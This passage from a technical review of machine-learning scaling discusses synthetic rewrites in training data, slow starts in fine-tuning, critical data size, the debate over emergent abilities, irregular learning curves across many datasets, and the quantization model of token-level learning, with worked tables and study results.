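R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of natural tokens available. The floor, E(R), now depends on the mixture, because a mixture closer to the test text allows a lower loss. F is a penalty for repeating natural text, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, and is zero when there is enough natural text to avoid repetition.

In the first of two settings, natural text was plentiful and computation was scarce. The rewriter was SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at the smallest budget, 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, to 32% at 10^22. Much of this rise occurs because rewriting adds proportionally less computation when the model being trained is larger. SmolLM2 needs about 7 billion operations to produce one rewritten token. Training on that token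 takes about 1 billion operations for a model with 170 million parameters and 132 billion for a model with 22 billion, so rewriting adds only about 5% for the larger model.

Roberts and colleagues tested the forecast by training a 22-billion-parameter model with 33 times as much computation as the largest run used for the fit. Its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. On a broad collection of text, it needed 0.983 bits to encode each byte (lower is better), compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on natural text and 0.972 for SmolLM2, the model that had rewritten the training text. The new model did better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 text sources with about a tenth of the training computation, so the rewriter's ability did not limit the new model's. The result also contradicts a forecast from another 2026 scaling law, by a different Qin and colleagues, that paraphrased text would stop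 helping models with more than 7 billion parameters.

For mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites in the training data reached 100%. At the largest budget, training only on rewrites lowered the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. SmolLM2 had been trained on specialized mathematics and code collections that were better than anything in the natural text used here, so its rewrites probably contained some information from them.

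The second setting largely removes this advantage. The team has only 5 billion natural tokens, and the rewriter is the same size as the final model and trained on the same tokens. Its only outside help was 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model. Such rewriting is close to pure augmentation, with new wording and almost no new facts. The best mixture with rewrites still beat the best natural-only run at every model size. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text got worse after about three passes through it. The best share of rewrites grew from 13% with a training budget equal to three passes through the natural text to 71% with a budget of 24 passes. On question answering, however, natural text alone did better until the budget exceeded six passes.

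### What sets the position of the plateau

These results suggest that the benefit of augmented or synthetic data depends on the variety of the source material, the quality of the generator, and the amount of real data the team already has. The evidence for these factors is uneven.

Trabucco and colleagues tested the effect of variety most directly. They kept the number of synthetic images constant and enlarged the pool of photographs that supplied captions and outlines, from the original 128 to a different photograph for every synthetic image. Detection improved as the pool grew, and it improved more when the generator used outlines as well as captions. When the outlines came only from the original photographs, captions alone had usually worked better. Li and colleagues attribute their plateau to limited variety, but they did not vary it.

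The effect of generator quality is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues deliberately misplaced the outlines that tell their generator where the arteries run. A detector trained on the resulting images scored 0.521, compared with 0.662 when the outlines were placed correctly, and did no better than one trained on the real images. Errors in generation can therefore remove the whole benefit of synthetic data, but Li and colleagues did not repeat the test at different ratios, so it doesn't show whether a better generator would move the plateau beyond 1:1. Roberts and colleagues used only one outside rewriter, but they cite a 2025 study by Maini and colleagues in which rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters did not produce more useful text.

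Geiping and colleagues varied the amount of real data across most of CINIC-10 to study augmentation. Trabucco and colleagues used between 32 and 512 real images and found that diverse synthetic data helped most at the low end. Li and colleagues also tested a second dataset, with 5,000 real angiograms from three centers. Adding synthetic images raised YOLOv8's score by 0.077 on this dataset, compared with 0.202 on ARCADE. Synthetic images alone did better than real ones on ARCADE but worse on the second dataset. The two datasets differ in more than size, so this comparison only suggests that synthetic images help less when there is more real data.

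The quality of the real data may matter as well as its amount. When Roberts and colleagues repeated their work with another collection of natural text, rewrites still helped, but less. They suspect that good natural text leaves less for a rewriter to improve.

A team whose synthetic data has stopped helping can cheaply test whether the problem is a lack of variety by keeping the number of synthetic examples constant and drawing them from more varied real material, including unlabeled material that it could not otherwise train on. If the score rises, generating more examples from the old sources would have wasted money. If it doesn't, the team can check a sample of the synthetic examples for wrong labels and lost details before paying for a better generator.

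## Minimum amounts of data and sudden improvements

Some methods show no benefit until a team has enough data or a large enough model, and then improve quickly. A method's minimum viable scale is the smallest amount of data or model size at which it beats guessing or a simple baseline. For the image models that Hestness and colleagues trained from scratch, this was about 25 images per class. A pretrained model often beats guessing from the start, but fine-tuning can still begin with a long stretch in which extra examples hardly help.

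### The slow start of fine-tuning

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 language models, most with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were translating English into Chinese, summarizing news articles, and following a mixed collection of instructions called FLAN. For each task, the researchers used training sets that doubled in size from 200 to 1,638,400 examples, and searched for good hyperparameters.

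On logarithmic axes, many of the curves started nearly flat, became steeper, and then followed a straight line. Lin and colleagues call the early stretch, where the loss falls slowly, the pre-power phase. For LaMini-GPT, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, six doublings of the translation data, from 200 examples to 12,800, lowered the loss by 14%. The next doubling lowered it by another 14%.

A power law with a floor cannot have this shape, because on logarithmic axes it is steepest at the start and can only flatten. Lin and colleagues therefore changed the formula to

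L = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the error floor, and B and β are constants. The new term, D_l, represents what the model had already learned about the task in pretraining. While D^β is much smaller than D_l, new examples barely change the sum D_l + D^β, so the loss stays nearly flat. Once D^β is much larger, D_l becomes negligible and the loss follows the ordinary power law. The two terms are equal when D is D_l^(1/β), so pretraining was equivalent to that many fine-tuning examples.

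In this example, D_l is 100 and β is 0.5, so pretraining is equivalent to 10,000 examples. The second column gives the reducible error as a share of its value before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning examples | Reducible error left | Cut by the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | |
| 1,000 | 76% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 24% | 52% |
| 1 million | 9% | 62% |
| 10 million | 3% | 66% |

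An ordinary power law with the same exponent would cut the reducible error by 68% every time. A study that began at 100,000 examples would measure only the last two cuts, which are nearly equal, so its results would give no reason to doubt the ordinary law. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why earlier work, including the experiments on Python code by Hernandez and colleagues, missed the slow start. The smallest training sets in those experiments had about 100,000 examples.

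The new formula fits much better on average, with a typical error of 0.007 on a logarithmic scale compared with 0.036 for the old one, even though both have four constants. The two fitted almost equally well for the largest model, OPT-6.7B, so not every model has a visible slow start. Qin and colleagues used the new formula for their curves on synthetic mathematics problems.

The interpretation of D_l as prior knowledge is less well supported than the fit itself. Lin and colleagues report that stronger pretrained models reach the steep part of the curve with fewer examples. But with the other constants fixed, a larger D_l delays the steep part, so a model with more prior knowledge should need more examples to reach it. The other constants also differ between models, which could resolve the conflict, but a good fit alone cannot show what causes the slow start. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the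 same two phases and proposes a different theory of the transition.

A slow start can lead a team to choose the wrong model. On the FLAN instructions, a Cerebras-GPT model with 256 million parameters had a lower loss than a LaMini-GPT model with 124 million at every dataset size up to 102,400 examples. At 12,800 examples, the losses were 2.90 and 3.42. With the full 1.6 million examples, the smaller model had the lower loss, 1.74 against 1.88.

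Fine-tuning on a very small training set can make a pretrained model worse. Fine-tuning Microsoft's Phi-2 on 200 examples raised its translation loss from 1.86 to 2.27, and it took 3,200 examples to bring the loss below 1.86. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that measures fetal heads on ultrasound images. Fine-tuning on two images from a cheap handheld probe raised its error against manual tracings from 9.5 to 11.8 millimeters. Accuracy generally improved from four images upward, but even the best result, at 16 images, was not reliably better than no fine-tuning. In *SFT-TA* (2025), language models fine-tuned to find themes in text reliably beat chance only after a few hundred examples.

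### Critical data size

Networks trained from scratch can have a much sharper threshold. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, studied how grokking depends on the amount of data. They trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

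The network memorized its training examples within about 400 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, it never got even half of the new sums right. With about 2,000, it got all of them right, but only after about 3,500 steps. With still more data, it needed only about 500 steps, so it learned the rule almost as soon as it had memorized the examples. Zhu and colleagues use the term "critical data size" for the smallest amount of data that lets a model generalize.

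The transition was smoother on real text. Zhu and colleagues trained similar networks to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. As they increased the amount of training data, final accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to about 80%. On Yelp reviews, using only a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Accuracy did jump within a single IMDB training run, where it stayed near 50% on new reviews for about 350,000 steps and then rose suddenly to about 87%.

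Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger language datasets let a network learn many more correlations, and that language requires messier internal representations than arithmetic does. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) presents a compatible theory, which treats training as movement between the procedures a network could use to produce answers. If a task has few procedures that work well, and barriers separate them from many bad ones, the network stays at a bad one for a long time and then improves abruptly. Remainder arithmetic is such a task. A review classifier can get some reviews right by using a few telling words, so its accuracy can rise in smaller steps.

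These experiments show that a minimum amount of data can exist, but they are a poor guide to how much data a product needs. To produce grokking on the reviews, Zhu and colleagues started the network with weights ten times their usual size and used little of the regularization that normally speeds up generalization. Their larger networks also needed more data, whereas the larger pretrained models in Lin and colleagues' study usually needed less. A pretrained model has already learned general features of language, so it does not have to learn them from the product team's examples.

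### All-or-nothing scores

A threshold can also come from how a team measures success. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
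| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model makes half as many mistakes in the second row as in the first, but it still completes few tasks. If the test has only 50 tasks, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 has a 56% chance of completing none of them, in which case it looks no better than a model that cannot do any of the steps. On a test with 1,000 tasks, it would complete about 12.

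All-or-nothing scoring hides early progress, but it does not by itself make the later rise sudden. If the error per step follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3, raising the share of completed tasks from 1% to 82% takes about 20,000 times as much data. The rise looks like a jump only if the team tests a few widely spaced dataset sizes.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. A system that checks its work can recover from some of them, and one difficult step may account for most failures. The formula assumes there is no such bottleneck, but measuring the accuracy of each step separately would reveal one.

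### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers who study large language models have also disagreed about whether a threshold is a property of the model or a result of how it is scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples from models that are now far behind the best available. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

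Some techniques also helped only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved results only at about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with about 100 billion parameters better at new tasks but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. Another group soon got the same benefit from fine-tuning smaller models with a different architecture, so that threshold depended on architecture as well as size.

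Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. On six of the tasks, cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They did not think scoring explained everything, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score creates the jumps. If a model's loss per token falls smoothly, its chance of getting one token right rises smoothly too. For an answer of K tokens, the chance of getting every token right is approximately

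accuracy = exp(−K·loss)

which stays near zero until the loss is small compared with 1/K. This is the 20-step example in another form. They tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit for every correct digit, the apparent jumps became steady improvements. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

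The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, a gap wide enough to make a gradual rise look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers.

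This is strong evidence about arithmetic, but later work found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. When they plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

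Du and colleagues checked the two exams with continuous scores. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without a model knowing any answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75^2 + 3·0.25^2 = 0.75. A model that guesses confidently does worse, so it can improve by becoming less confident. The models reached 0.75 before the threshold and did better only after it. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA may have the same cause, because they also used the Brier score.

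The model size needed to reach a given loss threshold depends on the amount of training data. In the earlier illustrative formula, L = 1.7 + 400/N^0.34 + 400/D^0.28, a model trained on a trillion tokens needs about 1.2 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2. With 100 billion tokens, it needs about 9 billion. With 10 billion tokens, no model can reach 2.2, because the constant and the data term already add up to more than 2.3. A team that only enlarged its model would then see performance stay at chance, even though more data could have taken it past the threshold.

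The figure of 2.2 is specific to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Lin and colleagues noticed that most of their models also left the slow phase of fine-tuning at a loss of about 2.2, but they measured a different loss on different text, so the match may be a coincidence.

Chance in training can also determine when a jump appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for models that could add the longer numbers and one for models that mostly could not. The share of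 successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

Zhao and colleagues also found a true minimum model size for this task. No single-layer model could handle the longer sums, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared in three-layer models, at a smaller size than the one at which success became the most common outcome. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous loss measure.

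Zhao and colleagues wanted to test a larger language model without training it from scratch 80 times, so they erased the last layers of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and retrained it from 80 random starts on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models did about as well as guessing or better. The lower group had not learned to answer in the required format, so the split mostly reflects whether a model had learned that format, more than how much it knew.

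The arithmetic and exam results can both be right. Strict scoring explains why GPT-3's arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly, but it cannot explain why the probability of a correct exam answer stayed flat in Du and colleagues' models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends changing the scoring method, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal progress before claiming that an ability emerged.

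### Interpreting a failed pilot

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 500 examples of a 20-step task and the model fails all 50 test cases. The company can't tell from this result alone whether the training set is too small or the method would never work. Other evidence can help, and most of it takes less work to gather than thousands of new examples.

The company should first score each step, which needs no further training. A per-step accuracy of 0.80 would make the failed test unsurprising and give the company a measure to track. It can then fine-tune on 125 and 250 examples to see whether step accuracy or loss improves with more data. If the loss falls faster with each doubling, the model is probably leaving the slow phase. Lin and colleagues could predict a model's final loss from small training sets, but less accurately when all the points came from the slow phase. Early improvement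 is therefore better evidence that more data will help than of how much data the company will need.

Some early gains are trivial, as when a model learns the answer format or becomes less confident in its guesses. To rule these out, the company can train a second model on the same examples with the answers shuffled. The second model can learn the format and the most common answers but not the task, so the first model has made progress only if it outperforms the second.

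Repeating the pilot with different random seeds helps show whether a failure was bad luck. If each run has a 20% chance of success, a single run fails 80% of the time, five runs all fail 33% of the time, and ten all fail 11% of the time. One clear success shows that the method can work at this scale, if the company confirms it on new test cases.

A stronger starting model may already be past the threshold. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a model trained from scratch on a shape-matching task scored 0% after both 1,000 and 5,000 steps, while a model pretrained on related tasks scored 69.5% and 77.7% after the same numbers of steps. A team that tried only training from scratch could easily have concluded that the task was impossible.

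Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a similar effect to forecast thresholds. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models rise above chance, and more fine-tuning data moves the threshold to weaker models still. They described this with

score = chance + s·max(T − L, 0)

T = k·(log D)^α + C

where L is the model's pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, T is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and s, k, α and C are fitted constants. After measuring T for several values of D, they extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This predicted when larger models would start to succeed without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, the models used for the forecast had only a quarter of the training computation that success required.

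Under the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for computation, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes almost three times as much computation, so even a forecast this close leaves a wide margin in the computation needed. Snell and colleagues also tested their method on benchmarks that larger models had already passed. The method can give a forecast for a task only if at least some fine-tuned models beat chance on it.

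If no version of the pilot improves on any measure, the method is more likely to be hopeless, but this doesn't prove it. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters with about eight times GPT-3's training computation. A company can rarely afford to test a method at that scale, so it usually has to decide whether the method is likely to succeed at a size it can afford.

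## Irregular curves on single tasks and smooth curves on average

Two studies from 2025 measured large collections of learning curves, one for spreadsheet-like data and one for language models, and both found many irregular curves. This suggests that plateaus and sudden improvements are not just rare exceptions that researchers notice because they are striking. The total loss of a language model still falls smoothly because it averages over a very large number of separate improvements.

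### Curves from 265 datasets

*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects theoretical cases in which more data makes a model worse, even on average over many random training sets, contrary to what most researchers expect. Loog and Viering report that many practitioners dismiss such cases as artificial and say they don't occur with real data, but reply that nobody has shown this. In the same year, a team that included both of them published LCDB 1.0, a large database of learning curves, and concluded that the large majority were well-behaved.

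Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, called that conclusion premature. Their new database covers 265 public datasets and 32 learning methods. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at each step, compared with 41% in the old database, so short bumps are easier to see. Yan and colleagues trained each method 25 times at each size, on different random splits of the data, and averaged the error rates.

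They then tested each averaged curve for two properties. A monotone curve never rises as data is added. A convex curve has steadily diminishing returns, which means that on ordinary axes it never lies above a straight line between two of its own points. A power law with a floor has both properties. If C(n) is the average error after training on n examples, the size of a monotonicity violation is

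largest rise = max [C(n_j) − C(n_i)] over all pairs of sizes with n_i < n_j

For convexity, they looked for the three sizes at which the middle point lies furthest above the line joining the outer two.

Noise alone will make almost any measured curve rise somewhere. Yan and colleagues therefore counted a violation only if a statistical test on the 25 runs supported it, and they required stronger evidence for curves with more pairs of sizes to compare. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so the usual significance threshold of 5% falls to about 0.004%.

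On the 72 most carefully curated datasets, 9.9% of the curves got significantly worse at some point as data was added, and 11.5% lacked steadily diminishing returns. In total, 14.9% had at least one of these problems, or 19% under a somewhat less strict correction. The same tests found problems in only 8.1% of the curves in the old database. A large majority of curves are still regular, as the earlier team had said.

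A few methods produce most of the irregular curves. The table shows the share of irregular curves for some of these methods, on the raw inputs and after each of two common ways of putting all inputs on a similar scale. Min-max scaling maps each input to the range from 0 to 1, and standardization gives each input a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Raw inputs | Min-max scaling | Standardization |
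|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 65.3% | 62.5% | 47.2% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.6% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Simple neural network | 29.2% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| Ridge classifier | 20.8% | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Nearest centroid | 5.6% | 18.1% | 6.9% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Scaling the inputs largely fixes the irregular curves of the neural network and the ridge classifier, but each needs a different kind of scaling. It does little for most other methods and makes the curves of nearest centroid worse. Yan and colleagues tested several newer methods on raw inputs only. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had no irregular curves on the 72 datasets, while TabNet, a neural network for tables, had them on 72% of the datasets.

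### Why more data can make a model worse

Some of these shapes have known causes. Linear discriminant analysis often shows peaking, in which the error falls, rises to a peak when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of input features, and then falls again. To separate the classes, the method estimates how the features vary together and then, in effect, divides by those estimates. Some of the estimates are close to zero, so small mistakes in them have large effects. Loog and Viering explain that near the peak, each new example adds another quantity to estimate and makes the existing estimates less reliable. The estimates become stable once there are many more examples than features.

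In dipping, the error starts to rise and never recovers. This can happen when a method cannot represent the true pattern and also minimizes something other than the error its users measure. Most classifiers minimize a smoother substitute for the error rate, because the error rate is hard to minimize directly. More data then brings the model closer to the one that minimizes the substitute, but that model may have a higher error rate than an earlier one. Most of the irregular curves from the sigmoid support vector machine show dipping, though Yan and colleagues could only check that the error was higher at the end of the measured curve than at some earlier point, and some of these curves might have recovered with more data.

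The simple neural network's curve had peaks at particular training set sizes for a more mundane reason. Its software processes the training data in batches, and the last batch contains whatever is left over. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 401 examples leaves a final batch of one, and a single unusual example can then disturb the whole model. The peaks vanished when the researchers standardized the inputs. A team that happened to test one of those sizes could have wrongly blamed the data it had just added.

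Yan and colleagues also found sudden improvements, which they believe nobody had documented before in learning curves from real datasets. The neural network's jumps disappeared with scaling. TabNet's jumps occurred mostly on small training sets, sometimes several times in one curve. The researchers suspect its default settings suit only large datasets, and TabNet does perform well on those.

All the methods ran with default settings, so it is unclear how many irregular curves would remain after careful tuning. But many teams start with the defaults, and irregular curves cause them practical problems. When Yan and colleagues fitted power laws to the curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones. Choosing a method was also harder when the methods' curves often crossed. A common shortcut is to test methods on small samples and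 drop the weakest, and this sometimes eliminated the method that would have been best on the full dataset.

Loog and Viering asked whether steady improvement is guaranteed when the true pattern is one the model can represent. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) shows that it is in several standard cases, with proofs produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. In one case, fitting a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance, each new example lowers the expected error, but by less than the one before. A product team can rarely be sure that its model can represent the true pattern, so it has no such guarantee.

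### Language models on 46 tasks

Language models are much larger than the models in LCDB 1.1, and their pretraining loss follows smooth scaling laws. Researchers would like to predict downstream scores from that loss. In the best case, the score follows a simple formula:

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score on a task, x is the model's loss on validation text it was not trained on, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often real tasks behave this way. They sorted the curves for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues into six categories.

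| Category | What happens as validation loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | The score improves smoothly and follows the formula |
| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction, for example by rising and then falling |
| Noisy | The score improves overall, but with large scatter |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | The score hardly changes at first and then rises sharply |

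Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The other 28 included well-known tests, so the irregular results do not come only from obscure ones.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between models pretrained on different data. Gadre and colleagues had pretrained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. A fair comparison has to measure both groups' loss on the same text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed better at any given loss when the validation text came from C4, but the C4 models seemed better when it was code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the two groups followed the same curve when the validation text came from C4, but the C4 models were clearly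 ahead when it was code.

The two comparisons used the same models and test scores and differed only in the horizontal axis. The reversal is probably because RedPajama includes program code and C4 contains very little. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without making it much better at conversation, so if a C4 model and a RedPajama model have the same loss on code, the C4 model is likely to be better at conversation.

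The trend a study finds on a task also depends on how researchers set up the test. Lourie and colleagues compared the first study's results with those of a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, which shared ten tasks with it. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first study but improved steadily in the second. The first study offered fewer answer choices, but the models and other details also differed, so the number of choices may not be the cause. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first study found a visible trend and the second found none, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show.

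Given the BoolQ result, 39% may not be a fixed property of language tasks. Some trendless tasks might show a trend over a wider range of models, and some breakthroughs may come from all-or-nothing scoring. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and say that better measurement might make more tasks predictable. For now, a team can't assume that its task will follow the formula just because others did.

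### One coin and all coins

Irregular curves can have a perfectly regular average. Loog and Viering describe a simple case, which they credit to Grünwald and Kotłowski. A program estimates a coin's probability of heads from repeated flips. It starts with every possible bias equally likely and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each flip. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability it gave to the next result).

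Before any flips, the program gives heads a probability of one half. If the coin is fair, this is already the best possible prediction, so any change makes it worse. After one head, the program raises the probability to two thirds, and its loss goes up. The calculation below compares this fair coin with the average over a large collection of coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Flips seen | Loss on a fair coin | Average loss over all coins |
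|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.587 |

The average loss falls with every flip, as theory guarantees when the program's starting assumption matches the collection. On the fair coin, the loss rises for two flips and then slowly returns to 0.693, so someone who has only a fair coin gains nothing from the flips.

### How steps add up to a smooth curve

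The same effect may explain why the loss of language models is so smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the skills are numbered from the most to the least common, the share of cases that need skill k is assumed to follow a power law:

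p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Once a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining errors come from cases that need the rarer ones. Adding up their shares gives a reducible error proportional to n^(−α). Suppose also that the model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn any skill. Rare skills then take more training data, because relevant examples turn up less often, and the number of skills learned from D examples grows in proportion to D^(1/(α+1)). Combining the two results gives

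reducible error ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

which is an ordinary power law in the amount of data, although every skill arrives in a single step.

For example, suppose α is 1, so that skill k is needed in a fraction 0.608/k² of all cases, and every skill takes 608 relevant examples to learn. Skill 1 then takes 1,000 training examples in total, skill 2 takes 4,000, and skill k takes 1,000·k². The error on each skill is 100% until the model has seen that many examples and 0% afterwards.

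| Training examples | Skills learned | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 1 million | 31 | 1.9% |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.6% |

After the first row, every tenfold increase in data divides the average error by about 3, close to the 3.2 that the formula gives for an exponent of 0.5. The curve is still a staircase, but the steps soon become too small to see. For example, learning skill 32 lowers the average error by only 0.06 percentage points.

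The straight line on a logarithmic plot depends on how widely the steps are spread. If all the skills in this example were equally common, the model would learn them all at the same moment, and the average would jump too. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) analyzes a similar model in which a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up. The learning curve is exponential if all situations are equally common, and a power law with the same exponent as above if their frequencies follow a power law. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and less on the learner.

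Michaud and colleagues tested their idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to discover which three bits mattered and tell whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. On individual subtasks, the networks failed below a certain amount of data and succeeded above it, while the average loss followed a power law with roughly the predicted exponent.

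The evidence from language models was much weaker. Michaud and colleagues looked at how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one size, but more often it improved at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Because they had only one model at each size, they also could not rule out that some of the sharp drops were noise.

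*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Researchers still build on it, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for training with repeated data.

### Watching single tokens during training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. The researchers, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and two universities, carried out more than 110 training runs. In the main run, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and repeatedly recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation text. Another 50 runs varied the amount of training data from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens, and 60 more varied the model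 size from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters.

For a typical token, the loss stayed high, dropped within a limited period and then stayed low. Wang and colleagues described each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

loss(t) = L_after + Δ·[1 − σ(λ·(t − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the training step, or the amount of data or model size in the other experiments. L_after is the token's final loss, Δ is the total drop, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. The learning time, τ, is the midpoint of the drop.

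The researchers then tried to rebuild the total loss from these pieces. They first calculated how fast each token's loss was falling at every point, which gives a short pulse centered on its learning time. The pulses had nearly the same shape when lined up by their centers, whether the tokens came from web pages, mathematics or code. The learning times varied widely and roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later.

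Finally, they replaced every token's own pulse with a copy of the average pulse, placed at that token's learning time, and added up the copies:

rate at which total loss falls at t ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(t − τ) dτ

where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times and g is the average pulse. The result closely matched the measured rate for training steps, data and model size. In further tests on a small model with 19 million parameters, using different training texts and two ways of dividing text into tokens, the rebuilt curve explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the measured one.

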